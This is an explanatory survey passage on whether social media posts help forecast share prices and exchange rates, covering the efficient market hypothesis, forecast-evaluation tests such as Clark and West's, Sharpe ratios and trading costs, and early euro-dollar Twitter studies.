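# Social media sentiment and the efficient market hypothesis: do public posts help to forecast asset prices?

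## What the two hypotheses claim

People comment every day on companies, currencies and the economy on Twitter (now X), on StockTwits, a message service for investors, and on Seeking Alpha, a site for longer articles about shares. Most of these posts are public. Since about 2010, economists and computer scientists have collected millions of them to see whether they help to forecast share prices, exchange rates and, later, cryptocurrency prices. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH), a long-standing theory in finance, implies that they should not, because traders have already acted on whatever a public post contains and the price reflects it.

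Studies of this kind usually forecast returns. A return is the percentage change in an asset's price over some period, plus any income such as a dividend. A share that goes from $100 to $102 in a day has returned 2 per cent. Researchers take two main measurements from the posts. Sentiment is a score for how favourable or unfavourable the posts are about an asset, or in mood generally. Attention is the number of posts about an asset or subject, whatever their tone. Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Market Signals from Social Media*, measured sentiment and attention separately in posts from 2013 to 2021. The distinction mattered because returns had tended to rise before days of high sentiment and to fall before days of high attention.

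### The efficient market hypothesis

The standard statement of the EMH comes from Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient when its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. He added straight away that nobody can test a definition so general, and he sharpened it with the idea of an expected return. Write Φₜ for the information in question at time t, and rₜ₊₁ for the return over the next period. Investors who have used all of Φₜ expect some return, E(rₜ₊₁ | Φₜ), which compensates them for the asset's risk. Whatever they did not expect is the surprise, z:

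zₜ₊₁ = rₜ₊₁ − E(rₜ₊₁ | Φₜ), with E(zₜ₊₁ | Φₜ) = 0.

Given everything in Φₜ, the surprise is zero on average, so no trading rule based only on Φₜ has an expected return above the normal reward for risk. Fama called this condition a "fair game".

The efficient market hypothesis relies on competition among traders. According to Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, if a signal shows that a share is worth more than its price, traders who see the signal will buy and push the price up until it reflects that information. Traders who act on the signal later can then no longer profit from it.

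The strength of the hypothesis depends on what information Φₜ includes, and Fama sorted the tests of his day accordingly. In the weak form, Φₜ includes only past prices and returns, so studying price charts can't help an investor beat the market. The semi-strong form adds all other obviously public information, such as earnings announcements, stock splits and new issues of securities. The strong form also adds private information, so even a company's own directors would have no advantage. Fama concluded in 1970 that there was no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms, and only limited evidence against the strong form.

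In *Efficient Capital Markets*, the sequel to his first review, Fama (1991) accepted that daily and weekly returns are predictable from past returns, though for individual shares the predictable part is a small fraction of the variance. He also renamed the three categories of test. Weak-form tests became "tests for return predictability", a wider category that included forecasts from variables such as dividend yields and interest rates. Semi-strong tests became "event studies", which follow prices around an announcement, and strong-form tests became "tests for private information". A forecast of next week's return from this week's posts looks more like a predictability test under the 1991 scheme, but the older term "semi-strong" still describes the information used.

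Public posts come under the semi-strong form because any market participant can get at them. Dietmar Janetzko of the Cologne Business School made this case in a paper on the euro-dollar rate. Janetzko (2014), in *Using Twitter to Model the EUR/USD Exchange Rate*, conceded that counts of tweets are harder to come by than a newspaper, but he regarded them as public all the same, which means that in an efficient market traders should swiftly work them into the exchange rate. He was less sure that the line between public and inside information still runs where it did in the 1960s and 1970s. Everyone has access to the raw posts. What a firm with enough computing power extracts from half a billion messages a day is another matter, and he suggested that it may equal or go beyond what insiders know. (Messages in a closed group raise no such puzzle. They are private information and belong to the strong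 form.)

### The hypothesis of sufficient predictive information

Janetzko also named the opposing claim the hypothesis of sufficient predictive information. It is the assumption that there is information on Twitter that "facilitates predicting variables of interest". He saw Twitter as a fast, global aggregator of news and opinion, but the hypothesis extends easily to other platforms. For financial markets, the variables of interest are prices. He counted as support any forecast of exchange rates that uses Twitter and is more accurate than the random walk, which forecasts that tomorrow's rate will equal today's. By the end of his paper he thought this test too lenient and also required the tweets to do better than a series of random numbers.

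The definition doesn't specify a period or how much a forecast must improve, and Janetzko expected the predictive power of any given word to come and go. A signal could meet the definition and still lose money for everyone who traded on it.

Under the semi-strong EMH, no public signal helps to forecast prices, whereas the hypothesis of sufficient predictive information is true if even one does. A single genuine success would therefore confirm the second hypothesis, but no number of failures can rule it out, because some other word list, platform or year might have worked.

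Genuine successes are hard to tell from luck. Suppose a researcher tries twenty worthless signals, unrelated to one another, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by accident. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With a hundred signals it is above 99 per cent. Janetzko's list began with 594 words. The problem would remain even if each researcher tried only one signal, because journals and readers see the successes of a whole profession. Fama warned in 1991 that when enough able people hunt for predictors, some predictors will look reliable by accident.

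He used calendar effects as an example. Researchers had found unusual returns in January, on Mondays, before holidays and at the end of the month. These four patterns held up when Lakonishok and Smidt tested them on data from before the original studies. Ariel's finding that shares earn most of a month's return in its first half did not hold up, and seems to have been peculiar to the years he studied.

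Lakonishok and Smidt ran an out-of-sample test, in which the researcher fits or chooses a forecasting model on one stretch of data and judges it on another that played no part in the choice. Most out-of-sample tests of social media signals are backtests, in which the researcher runs the model over historical data one day at a time, as if the later days had not yet happened. Backtests are weaker evidence than forecasts made in real time, because the researcher knows how the period turned out and can unintentionally let that knowledge influence the choice of words, dates or platform.

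A real pattern can also fail out of sample. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, argued that stable forecasting patterns are unlikely to last because investors who discover them trade on them and so destroy them. If a signal worked in 2012 but had stopped working by 2015, the failure alone does not show whether it was an accident from the start or was real until too many people knew of it. They also held that a test of efficiency has to be based on profits that someone could have made in real time, a harder standard than forecast accuracy.

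### Efficiency without a random walk

Janetzko treated the claim that the random walk predicts prices best as a corollary of the EMH, and other tests of social media signals also use the random walk as a stand-in for the EMH. But the random walk is a stronger claim, so a forecast that beats it does not necessarily refute the EMH. The confusion has historical causes. According to Fama's 1970 account, evidence that share prices moved almost at random accumulated in the 1950s and early 1960s, before anyone had a proper theory of why they should, and economists then built their theory around the random walk. Samuelson and Mandelbrot worked out the more general fair-game version only in 1965 and 1966.

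A strict random walk requires price changes to be independent of one another and always come from the same distribution. An efficient market requires only that the return be, on average, the normal reward for risk. Investors who dislike risk will hold shares only at a price low enough to leave them an expected gain, so share prices should drift upwards. A premium of 5 per cent a year comes to about 0.02 per cent per trading day, which is small compared with ordinary daily price changes, but it adds up over months.

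The reward for bearing risk can also change over time. In 1991 Fama reviewed evidence that the dividend yield, the ratio of dividends to price, accounts for around a quarter of the variance of share returns over two to four years. Expected returns appeared to be high after the economy had been doing badly, when people have less wealth and may want a higher return for bearing risk. Such returns are predictable, but the market may still be efficient. Similarly, gloomy posts in a recession might forecast high returns only because gloom tends to coincide with a high reward for risk.

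Tests of market efficiency face what Fama called the joint-hypothesis problem. Deciding whether a return was abnormally high requires a model of the normal return for an asset of that risk, so every test of efficiency also tests that model. If a signal forecasts returns, the market is inefficient, the model of risk is wrong, or both, and the result does not show which. Fama concluded that market efficiency is not testable by itself, but he thought the research well worth doing because it had taught economists how returns behave.

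For social media, the problem is arguably mildest at horizons of a day or a few days, because popularity on Twitter seems unlikely to raise the return that investors require on a share by half a per cent overnight. The problem is more serious for strategies that hold assets for weeks or end up owning mainly small, volatile companies.

Some kinds of predictability do not bear on the EMH. The fair-game condition concerns the average return, whereas under a random walk, as Fama noted in 1970, past information is irrelevant to the entire distribution of returns. Posts could therefore forecast volatility, the spread of returns, and contradict a strict random walk without contradicting the EMH. An investor who knows only that tomorrow will be turbulent does not know whether to buy or sell. Options are a partial exception because their prices depend on expected volatility, so a forecast that beat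 the one already built into them would count against efficiency in the options market. Forecasts of trading volume do not bear on the EMH either, since it is a claim about prices.

The distinction affects how to read early work in the field. In 2004, Antweiler and Frank studied messages about shares in internet chat rooms. Three years later, Tetlock summarized their results in *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, reporting that message activity was related to trading volume and volatility, but that bullish messages had no significant effect on returns. Message boards may well matter to markets, but these results are not evidence against the EMH.

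### Information that costs something

In its pure form the EMH has a difficulty of its own. If prices already contain all information, nobody has a reason to pay for gathering it, and then it is unclear how it would get into prices. In 1980 Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, turned this puzzle into a model. There is a safe asset and a risky one, and the payoff of the risky asset is

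u = θ + ε,

where any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who pay will buy when θ is high and sell when it is low, and in doing so they push θ into the price. Traders who do not pay look at the price and try to work θ out from it. They succeed only in part, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price may mean good news or mere scarcity.

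How many traders pay? While few do, the price reveals little and paying is worthwhile. As more do, those who saved their money can learn more from the price for nothing, and the advantage of paying shrinks. The market settles where both choices leave a trader equally well off. At that point the share of the variation in θ that the price fails to reveal is

1 − ρ² = (e²ᵃᶜ − 1) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between the price and θ, a measures the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, in effect how much there is to learn compared with what nobody can know. If n is 1 and a times c is 0.05, about 10.5 per cent stays hidden. Halve the cost and the figure falls to about 5 per cent. For a given n it reaches zero only when information is free.

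The random variation in supply does not appear in the formula because its two effects cancel exactly in this model. More variation makes θ harder to infer from the price, but it also makes information more worth buying, which draws in more informed traders. Without any variation in supply, the market has no equilibrium. If anyone pays for information, the price reveals all of it, and each payer would do better to stop. If no one pays, someone would gain by starting, provided the cost is low enough. Grossman and Stiglitz said they wanted to redefine the notion of efficient markets, not destroy it.

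Fama came to accept much of this. In 1991 he called the extreme version of the EMH "surely false" because information and trading always cost something, and he kept it only as a clean benchmark. He considered a version he credited to Jensen economically sensible. In that version, prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it would no longer earn more than it costs.

Reading one social media post is free, but collecting millions of them, removing the advertisements and scoring the rest costs money. Even a well-functioning market should leave a small gain for the people who do this work, and that gain should shrink as the work gets cheaper. A forecast slightly better than the random walk is therefore compatible with the sensible version of the EMH, which allows for these costs. It would contradict that version only if the improvement were worth more than it costs to obtain and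 trade on.

A strategy's gains also have to be weighed against its risk. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe investment such as a short-term government bill pays) divided by the standard deviation of that return, given per year. A strategy that earns 6 per cent a year more than the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 12 per cent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Small daily advantages can look impressive as annual ratios because average gains grow in proportion to the number of days, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. A daily ratio of 0.05 becomes about 0.8 over a year of 252 trading days. But anyone who trades every day also pays costs every day, and trading costs of 0.05 per cent a day would cancel an advantage of the same size.

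### Slow news and passing pressure

If posts do forecast returns, this could happen in two main ways, each producing a different pattern in prices.

Posts may contain real information about an asset's value that traders are slow to absorb. For example, customers might complain about a faulty product weeks before the company reports falling sales. The price drops partway at first, keeps falling as word spreads, and then stays down because the bad news was true. Tetlock, Saar-Tsechansky and Macskassy (2007), in *More Than Words*, found evidence of a similar lag with newspapers. A higher share of negative words in news stories about a firm forecast lower earnings, and the firm's share price briefly underreacted to those words.

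Alternatively, posts may reveal, or even cause, trading that has nothing to do with an asset's value. Tetlock explained the mechanism with a model from De Long and colleagues. In this model, some investors, known as noise traders, hold beliefs about future dividends that differ randomly from the correct ones. Arbitrageurs hold correct beliefs, but they dislike risk or lack capital, so they limit how much they trade against the noise traders. When the noise traders become pessimistic, they sell, and the arbitrageurs buy only at a discount, so the price falls below the asset's value. The price recovers when the pessimism passes.

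If traders slowly absorb bad news worth $3 a share, a $100 share might close at $99, $98 and $97 on successive days and remain at $97. If the fall comes from temporary selling pressure, the share might close at $99 and $98 and be back at $100 within a fortnight. The two paths are identical for the first two days, so researchers have to follow the price for weeks to distinguish them, because the next day's return is the same in both cases.

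It also matters whether the posts come before the trading or after it. If gloomy posts precede the selling, they forecast a fall and then a recovery. If people post gloomily because the price has already dropped, their posts forecast only the recovery, and the way to profit is to buy when sentiment is bad. Tetlock thought a mixture was most likely, in which case the recovery should be larger than the fall that follows the posts. If sentiment causes only temporary price pressure, trading should be heavy on both very gloomy and very cheerful days, because noise traders and arbitrageurs trade with each other most when sentiment is extreme. If prices instead absorb information slowly, there is no definite prediction for volume. Tetlock also allowed that a text might forecast neither returns nor volume, either because traders had already priced in its contents or because it contained no information.

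Tetlock's evidence, from the daily "Abreast of the Market" column in the Wall Street Journal from 1984 to 1999, fitted the view that sentiment moves prices temporarily. Prices fell after pessimistic columns and then reversed, and trading was heavy after unusually high or low pessimism. On social media, the result seems to depend on what is measured. Cookson and colleagues found that the market's gains before days of high sentiment reversed over the next twenty days, whereas its losses before days of high attention continued.

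But a reversal does not prove that investors held mistaken beliefs. If they suddenly require a higher return, perhaps because they have become more fearful, the price must fall at once so that later returns can be higher, and those returns then bring it back up. Fama, drawing on his work with French, pointed out that nobody can tell this rational path from an irrational bubble by looking at prices alone. Tetlock likewise left readers to decide whether his measure of pessimism captured sentiment or risk aversion. The drift that follows genuine bad news is harder to explain by risk, at least over a few days, because investors would have to demand a lower return from a company just as its prospects worsened.

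## Turning the hypotheses into rival forecasts and judging the result

Researchers compare the two hypotheses by writing each one as a forecasting model, running both models over the same days and checking which forecasts are closer to the prices that followed. The models are simple, but judging them fairly is harder because even a valuable signal improves a daily forecast very little, and a worthless one can look just as good for a year or two.

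### The models

Let sₜ be the logarithm of an asset's price at the close of day t. For small changes, the difference sₜ₊₁ − sₜ is then the return rₜ₊₁. The random walk without drift, which stands in for the EMH, is

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + eₜ₊₁,

where eₜ₊₁ is an error that averages zero and that nobody can forecast. The forecast return is therefore zero every day. A random walk with drift adds a constant to the right-hand side, and the price then tends to climb or fall at a steady rate.

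The simplest model for the hypothesis of sufficient predictive information is an autoregression with an added social signal, or ARX. An autoregression forecasts a series from its own past, and the X stands for "exogenous", meaning that the signal comes from outside the price series:

rₜ₊₁ = a + φrₜ + βxₜ + eₜ₊₁.

Here xₜ might be a sentiment score for all the posts about a share up to the close of day t. If posts improve on return forecasts based on today's return alone, β differs from zero. When a, φ and β are all zero, the ARX model becomes the random walk, so statisticians call the two models nested.

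Janetzko used a regARIMA model, which begins with an ordinary regression of the (logged) exchange rate y on a daily tweet count x:

yₜ = βxₜ + zₜ.

The remainder, z, follows an ARIMA model, which describes a series by its own past values and past errors. In a common version,

zₜ − zₜ₋₁ = φ(zₜ₋₁ − zₜ₋₂) + eₜ + θeₜ₋₁,

so that each day's change in z depends on the previous day's change, through φ, and on the previous day's error, through θ. Janetzko let a computer routine choose the number of lags and differences afresh for every stretch of data. This model also contains the random walk, because setting β, φ and θ to zero leaves yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

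The ARX and regARIMA models imply different price paths for a burst of posting. Suppose a scandal doubles the number of posts about a company for one day. In the ARX model with φ at zero, the burst changes only the next day's return, and the price stays at its new level. In the regARIMA model with φ and θ at zero, the price depends on the level of posting, so it moves with the burst and returns when posting falls back to normal. The ARX model therefore suits news that traders absorb slowly, and the regARIMA model suits temporary selling pressure.

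The regARIMA equation pairs each day's price with the same day's count of posts, so a forecast of tomorrow's price needs tomorrow's count, which is not yet known. A researcher can forecast the count as well, or use an earlier day's count instead. Using the count actually recorded on the forecast day explains the price after the event and does not forecast it.

### Why "no change" is the forecast to beat

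In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that the random walk forecast exchange rates better than the leading economic models, which explain a currency's value by such things as money supplies, interest rates, output and trade balances. *Exchange Rate Predictability* (Rossi, 2013), a review of the work that followed, explains that Meese and Rogoff gave the economic models an advantage by using the actual later values of money, output and the rest, which no forecaster could have had. Poor forecasts of those figures therefore could not explain why the economic models did worse.

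Thirty years later, Rossi found that some predictors of exchange rates beat the random walk for some countries and short periods, but none did so consistently. The most promising were countries' net foreign assets and the variables in the Taylor rule, a formula that relates a central bank's interest rate to inflation and output. She found the random walk without drift to be the toughest benchmark, and warned that an easier one makes the model under test look better. Among studies of non-linear models, for instance, the one with the most favourable evidence used a random walk with drift as its benchmark, while the two with the least favourable evidence used a random walk without drift.

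Jackson and Magkonis (2024) found a similar result in *Exchange rate predictability*. They collected 8,413 forecast errors from about forty years of published studies and divided each by the random walk's error. The ratio averaged 1.042, so the models' errors were about 4 per cent larger. Only 2.4 per cent of these results came from daily or weekly data, the frequencies at which most researchers use social media. Those forecasts had errors roughly 9 per cent lower than forecasts from monthly data, other things equal, but the difference was not statistically significant after allowing for similarities between results from the same study. Studies in the top journals reported better forecasts, which Jackson and Magkonis interpret as publication bias, though better journals could also attract better models. Studies published after Rossi's review did no better than those before it.

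Economists have been better at explaining exchange rates than at forecasting them. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, found that a standard model of the dollar fit the data poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s and that its fit has improved almost continuously since. But a model can fit past data well and still forecast badly. Rossi also describes Engel and West's theoretical explanation for why a currency might behave almost like a random walk even if the economy determines its value. If traders give the distant future nearly as much weight as the present, today's rate already reflects most of what they expect, so it moves mainly on news.

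As Rossi insists, the random walk and the EMH are different claims for currencies too. In an efficient currency market with no reward for risk, the expected change in an exchange rate equals the gap between the two countries' interest rates, since otherwise investors would move their money to the country with the better total return. The distinction hardly matters for daily forecasts. If American interest rates are 2 percentage points a year above those in the euro area, the dollar should lose about 0.008 per cent per trading day against the euro, whereas the standard deviation of the daily change in the euro-dollar rate was 0.57 per cent between October 2013 and March 2016 (Gholampour and van Wincoop, 2017, *What can we Learn from Euro-Dollar Tweets?*). For shares, which tend to drift upwards, a constant average return is often the fairer benchmark.

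### A forecasting race, step by step

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 trading days of prices and posts, about four years' worth. She estimates a, φ and β by fitting the ARX model to days 1 to 500, then puts day 500's return and signal into the equation to forecast the return on day 501. Next she moves the estimation window forward by a day, refits the model to days 2 to 501 and forecasts day 502. Repeating this gives her 500 one-step forecasts, each made only from data that existed at the time. This method is called a rolling window. Some researchers instead keep all the earlier data and let the window grow.

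There is no correct window length, because a short window adapts faster when the relationship changes, while a long one gives more precise estimates. Across the exchange-rate studies in Rossi's review, windows ranged from 42 to 216 observations, and the results for some models changed substantially with the length.

The procedure fails if later information gets into the earlier forecasts. Rossi gives the example of a researcher who removes a trend from the data using the whole sample, so that the forecast for 1990 depends on figures from 2000. The same happens if someone rescales tweet counts by their average over the full period or tunes a word list on posts from the test days. The daily cutoff for posts also has to match the time at which prices are recorded. Gholampour and van Wincoop ended each day's batch of tweets at noon in New York because the Federal Reserve reports its daily exchange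 rates for that hour.

To score the forecasts, let fₜ be the forecast return for day t and P the number of forecasts. The mean squared forecast error and the mean absolute error are

MSFE = (1/P) Σ (rₜ − fₜ)², MAE = (1/P) Σ |rₜ − fₜ|.

For the random walk, f is always zero, so its MSFE is the average squared return. MSFE and MAE can rank models differently, because squaring makes large misses count for more. A model that misses by 0.3 per cent on each of four days has an MSFE of 0.09 and an MAE of 0.3. A model that is exactly right on three days and misses by 0.8 per cent on the fourth has a worse MSFE, 0.16, but a better MAE, 0.2.

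A lower score may be luck. The usual check is a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. For each day, the researcher subtracts the model's squared error from the random walk's:

dₜ = rₜ² − (rₜ − fₜ)².

She then divides the average of d by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of d divided by √P. If the two forecasts were equally accurate, the result would exceed 1.645 by chance about 5 per cent of the time. This threshold is unreliable when one model is nested in the other.

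### Why the larger model is expected to lose

Suppose the signal is worthless and the true β is zero. The random walk has no β, so it is correct in this case. The larger model has to estimate β from limited data, and the estimate is almost never exactly zero, so its forecasts contain noise. In the long run this noise makes its MSFE higher than the random walk's, even though the two models would be identical if the researcher knew the true coefficients.

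Multiplying out the square shows how much worse:

rₜ² − (rₜ − fₜ)² = 2rₜfₜ − fₜ².

If the signal is worthless, the forecast is unrelated to the return, so 2rₜfₜ averages zero and only −fₜ² remains, which is never positive. For example, returns might be equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5 per cent while the model forecasts +0.1. When the price rises, the model's squared error is 0.16, against 0.25 for a forecast of no change, a gain of 0.09. When the price falls, the model's squared error is 0.36, a loss of 0.11. The average is a loss of 0.01, the square of the forecast.

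Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, simulated this situation with numbers resembling monthly exchange rates. With 120 months in each window and 144 forecasts, the larger model, which included a useless predictor, had the higher MSFE in 90.3 per cent of simulations. As a result, the Diebold-Mariano test usually gave a false positive in favour of the larger model less than 2 per cent of the time, although it was designed to do so 10 per cent of the time. When Clark and West made the predictor useful, in line with their exchange-rate data, the test detected it in only about 9 per cent of simulations.

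Their correction is to add the penalty back. For each day they compute

rₜ² − [(rₜ − fₜ)² − fₜ²],

and then test whether the average is above zero in the usual way. In the simulations with a useful predictor, the corrected test detected it 48 per cent of the time. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, extended the method to benchmarks that have coefficients of their own, such as a constant average return. The penalty to add back is then the squared difference between the two forecasts. A journal printed this version a year later, which is why other researchers usually cite the test as Clark and West (2007).

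The correction changed some conclusions. In their 2004 paper, Clark and West used the gap between interest rates to forecast monthly changes in the dollar against four currencies. The no-change forecast had the lower MSFE for three, but the corrected test rejected the no-change forecast for the Canadian dollar and the Swiss franc. Some models still do no better than the benchmark after the correction. In their 2006 paper, Clark and West used the ratio of dividends to prices to forecast monthly returns on American shares from 1964 to 2004. The model's MSFE was 19.57, against 18.92 for a constant average return, and subtracting the correction of 0.67 only made the two about equal.

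Rossi objects to reading too much into the corrected test. It measures whether the predictor would help if the researcher knew the true coefficients, but a real forecaster has to estimate them, and the estimation errors make the forecasts less accurate. A model can therefore pass Clark and West's test and still do worse than a forecast of no change. This is why studies of the same predictor can reach opposite conclusions if they use different tests.

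### The corrected test as a trading record

Against a no-change forecast, Clark and West's adjusted term reduces to something much simpler. The squared returns cancel, and so do the squared forecasts:

rₜ² − (rₜ − fₜ)² + fₜ² = 2rₜfₜ.

It is twice the actual return times the forecast return. A trader who buys in proportion to the forecast holds twice as much when f is 0.2 per cent as when it is 0.1, and sells short (bets on a fall) when f is negative. Her profit on day t is proportional to rₜfₜ. The factor of 2 does not affect the test, because it multiplies the average and the standard error alike. So the test is whether her positions made money, before costs.

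Profit and MSFE can rank a model and the random walk in opposite orders. Rossi points out that a model could get the direction right every time and still have a higher MSFE than the random walk because it exaggerates the size of the moves. If a price moves by 1 per cent a day and the model always forecasts 3 per cent in the right direction, its error is 2 per cent each day and the random walk's is 1 per cent, yet a trader who followed the model would make a large profit. Shrinking the forecasts by a suitable factor would bring their MSFE below the random walk's, as it would whenever the average of rₜfₜ is positive, but the forecaster has to know the factor in advance.

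The test statistic is the average daily profit divided by its standard error. Since the standard error is the standard deviation of the profit divided by √P, the statistic equals the strategy's daily Sharpe ratio times √P. Converted to yearly terms,

test statistic = yearly Sharpe ratio × √(years of forecasts).

With two and a half years of daily forecasts, a signal passes at the 5 per cent level if the strategy's Sharpe ratio is at least 1.04.

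### How small a useful signal is

This link makes it possible to convert between the figures that studies report. The conversions below assume 250 trading days a year, normally distributed returns with an average near zero, and no trading costs.

The hit rate is the share of days on which a forecast gets the direction right. Suppose a trader bets the same amount every day, and her mistakes are unrelated to the size of the day's move. If the standard deviation of the daily return is σ, the average size of a move is about 0.8σ. With a hit rate of 55 per cent, she earns that amount on 55 per cent of days and loses it on 45 per cent, for an average profit of 0.10 × 0.8σ = 0.08σ a day. The standard deviation of her profit is almost exactly σ, so her daily Sharpe ratio is 0.08. Multiplying by √250, which is 15.8, gives a yearly ratio of about 1.3, which many professional investors would be glad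 to have.

The R-squared of a forecast is the share of the variance of returns that it explains. If positions are proportional to the forecast, the daily Sharpe ratio is close to the square root of the daily R-squared. A yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 is a daily ratio of 1/15.8, or 0.063, which corresponds to a daily R-squared of about 0.004. A signal that leaves 99.6 per cent of the daily variance unexplained can therefore produce a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.

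The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, which follows from the formula for the test statistic. Gholampour and van Wincoop's trading strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.09 over 633 days, or 2.5 years, so its standard error should be about 0.63. They reported 0.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 2.27.

| Yearly Sharpe ratio | Hit rate with equal bets | Daily R-squared | Years until the ratio is two standard errors above zero | Average gain per day on EUR/USD, before costs |
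|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 51.0% | 0.025% | 64 | 0.009% |
| 0.5 | 52.0% | 0.1% | 16 | 0.018% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 0.4% | 4 | 0.036% |
| 2 | 57.9% | 1.6% | 1 | 0.072% |

Even these waiting times are too short, because after 16 years a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 has only an even chance of showing a measured ratio two standard errors above zero. Few collections of social media posts cover that long a period, so most studies cannot distinguish a modest signal from none.

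The hit-rate column depends heavily on the assumption about when mistakes happen. A signal that tends to be right on days of large moves needs a lower hit rate. In a linear model with normal errors, for example, a daily R-squared of 0.4 per cent goes with a hit rate of only 52 per cent. A signal that is right on quiet days and wrong on turbulent ones can lose money at 55 per cent. Hit rates from short tests are also imprecise. For someone who merely guesses, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points over 400 days and 13 points over 15 days, the length of the test in a well-known study of Twitter mood by Bollen and co-authors.

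The conversions also show why a good signal can fail on MSFE. According to Clark and West's 2004 paper, a model that estimates only a constant from R observations should have an MSFE larger than the random walk's by a fraction 1/R, which is 10 per cent with 10 observations and 1 per cent with 100. Each further coefficient adds roughly the same again. Estimation noise therefore raises the MSFE of a model with a constant and one social signal, fitted to a year of daily data, by about 0.8 per cent. A signal good enough for a Sharpe ratio of 1 lowers it by only 0.4 per cent, so the researcher would need a window of about 500 days just to match the random walk.

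Spreading the bets over many assets shortens the wait for a reliable estimate of the Sharpe ratio. Observing the same strategy every hour does not, because the standard error depends on the number of years. If a signal supported a Sharpe ratio of 0.16 on each of 100 shares with unrelated returns, the whole portfolio would have a ratio of 1.6. Real shares tend to rise and fall together, so the benefit is smaller, but it is still the main statistical advantage of studying hundreds of shares rather than one currency.

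### What trading costs leave

Daily gains on currencies are small. The euro-dollar rate moves by 0.57 per cent a day, so a strategy as volatile as the currency itself and with a Sharpe ratio of 1 earns 0.57/15.8, or about 0.036 per cent, per day. On a position of €100,000 that is €36 before costs.

How much of this profit remains after trading costs depends on how often the signal changes. Suppose the trader always holds a €100,000 position, long or short, and the signal flips on half of all days. Each reversal means trading €200,000, so she trades €100,000 a day on average. If each trade costs 0.01 per cent of its value, she pays €10 of her €36 and her Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to about 0.72. At 0.036 per cent she makes nothing. A signal that flips one day in ten costs a fifth as much to follow, which is one reason to prefer slow-moving measures of sentiment if they forecast equally well.

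The same Sharpe ratio leaves more room for trading costs on a more volatile asset. For a share that moves by 2 per cent a day, an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 corresponds to an average excess return of about 0.13 per cent a day. But volatile shares are often those of small companies, and these shares tend to cost more to trade.

### Choosing among many signals

All these figures apply to a single signal that the researcher fixed in advance. If she tries many and reports the best, luck alone can produce an excellent result. Over two and a half years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is 0.63, so the best of 20 unrelated worthless signals will have a ratio of about 1.2 on average, and the best of 100 about 1.6.

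The crudest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of signals. With 100 signals and a 5 per cent limit, each signal has to be significant at the 0.05 per cent level, so its test statistic has to reach 3.3 instead of 1.645. This is too strict if the signals overlap. Janetzko's shortlist included "bank", "banks" and "banking", which probably count as fewer than three independent tests.

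Halbert White's Reality Check, from 2000, accounts for the overlap between signals. The researcher records each signal's daily gain over the benchmark and notes the largest average gain. She then builds thousands of artificial histories by drawing blocks of days at random from the real one, keeping all the signals' results for a given day together to preserve the overlap. In each history she subtracts each signal's real average gain from its artificial one, so that no signal has a true advantage, and again notes the largest result. If the real winner's average gain exceeds the largest result in 95 per cent of the artificial histories, she can reject the idea that luck and searching explain it.

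Adding poor signals to the list makes it harder for a good one to pass the Reality Check, because the method treats them all as though they were as good as the benchmark. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, published in 2005, largely removes the influence of signals that did much worse than the benchmark. It also divides each gain by its standard error, so that one erratic signal does not set the threshold for the rest. For nested models, either test should use trading profits or Clark and West's adjusted terms, since raw differences in MSFE would bring back the bias against the larger model.

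Neither test can allow for signals that the researcher tried and left off the list.

A noise covariate is a safeguard that takes less work. The researcher puts a random series through the same procedure and measures how well it does, as Janetzko did with one made from shuffled tweet counts. But if 17 worthless signals are compared with one random series, the best of the 17 will beat it 17 times out of 18. A fair test compares the best of 17 real signals with the best of 17 random ones, and repeats this many times.

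The most convincing remedy is an out-of-sample test that the researcher runs only once, on a final stretch of data that nobody has looked at. An example from exchange-rate research shows why. In 1995 Nelson Mark reported that money supplies and output helped to forecast exchange rates several years ahead, but Rossi recounts that the result disappeared when Kilian and Groen extended his sample.

But an untouched sample has to be long to distinguish a good strategy from a worthless one. If a researcher with three years of tweets reserves the last six months, the annualized Sharpe ratio in those months has a standard error of about 1.4. A worthless strategy then has about a one in four chance of showing a ratio above 1, and a strategy with a true ratio of 1 has about the same chance of losing money.

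## Forecasting races for exchange rates

Most researchers who have tested social media signals against the random walk in the currency market have used the euro-dollar rate. People discuss the two currencies constantly, and the rate changes around the clock on weekdays. Nearly every team reports some improvement over the random walk. How meaningful these improvements are depends on which hour's or day's posts each forecast used and how many signals the researchers tried.

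### Traders' price targets, hour by hour

Papaioannou, Russo and colleagues (2013), in *Can social microblogging be used to forecast intraday exchange rates?*, collected 20,250 tweets containing the phrase "buy EUR/USD" from 25 October 2010 to 5 January 2011. Most of the tweets reported limit orders, which are instructions to buy or sell only at a stated price or better. Some online brokers publish these orders on behalf of their small clients. The researchers took each order's target price as a sign of where the client thought the rate was going. They averaged the targets for each hour, so their signal is a price, such as 1.3475 dollars per euro.

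They presented the study as a test of the strong form of the EMH, because an order reveals one trader's private belief. But an order posted on Twitter is public information, so it belongs under the semi-strong form.

Their main model was an ARX with up to ten past prices and up to ten past tweet averages. They also trained a small neural network, a more flexible model, on the same inputs. They fitted both on the first 60 per cent of the hours and tested them on the remaining 40 per cent without refitting. In one fitted ARX, the last price has a coefficient of 0.974 and the tweet coefficients sum to about 0.026, so the forecast starts from the current rate and moves roughly 3 per cent of the way towards the prices in recent orders.

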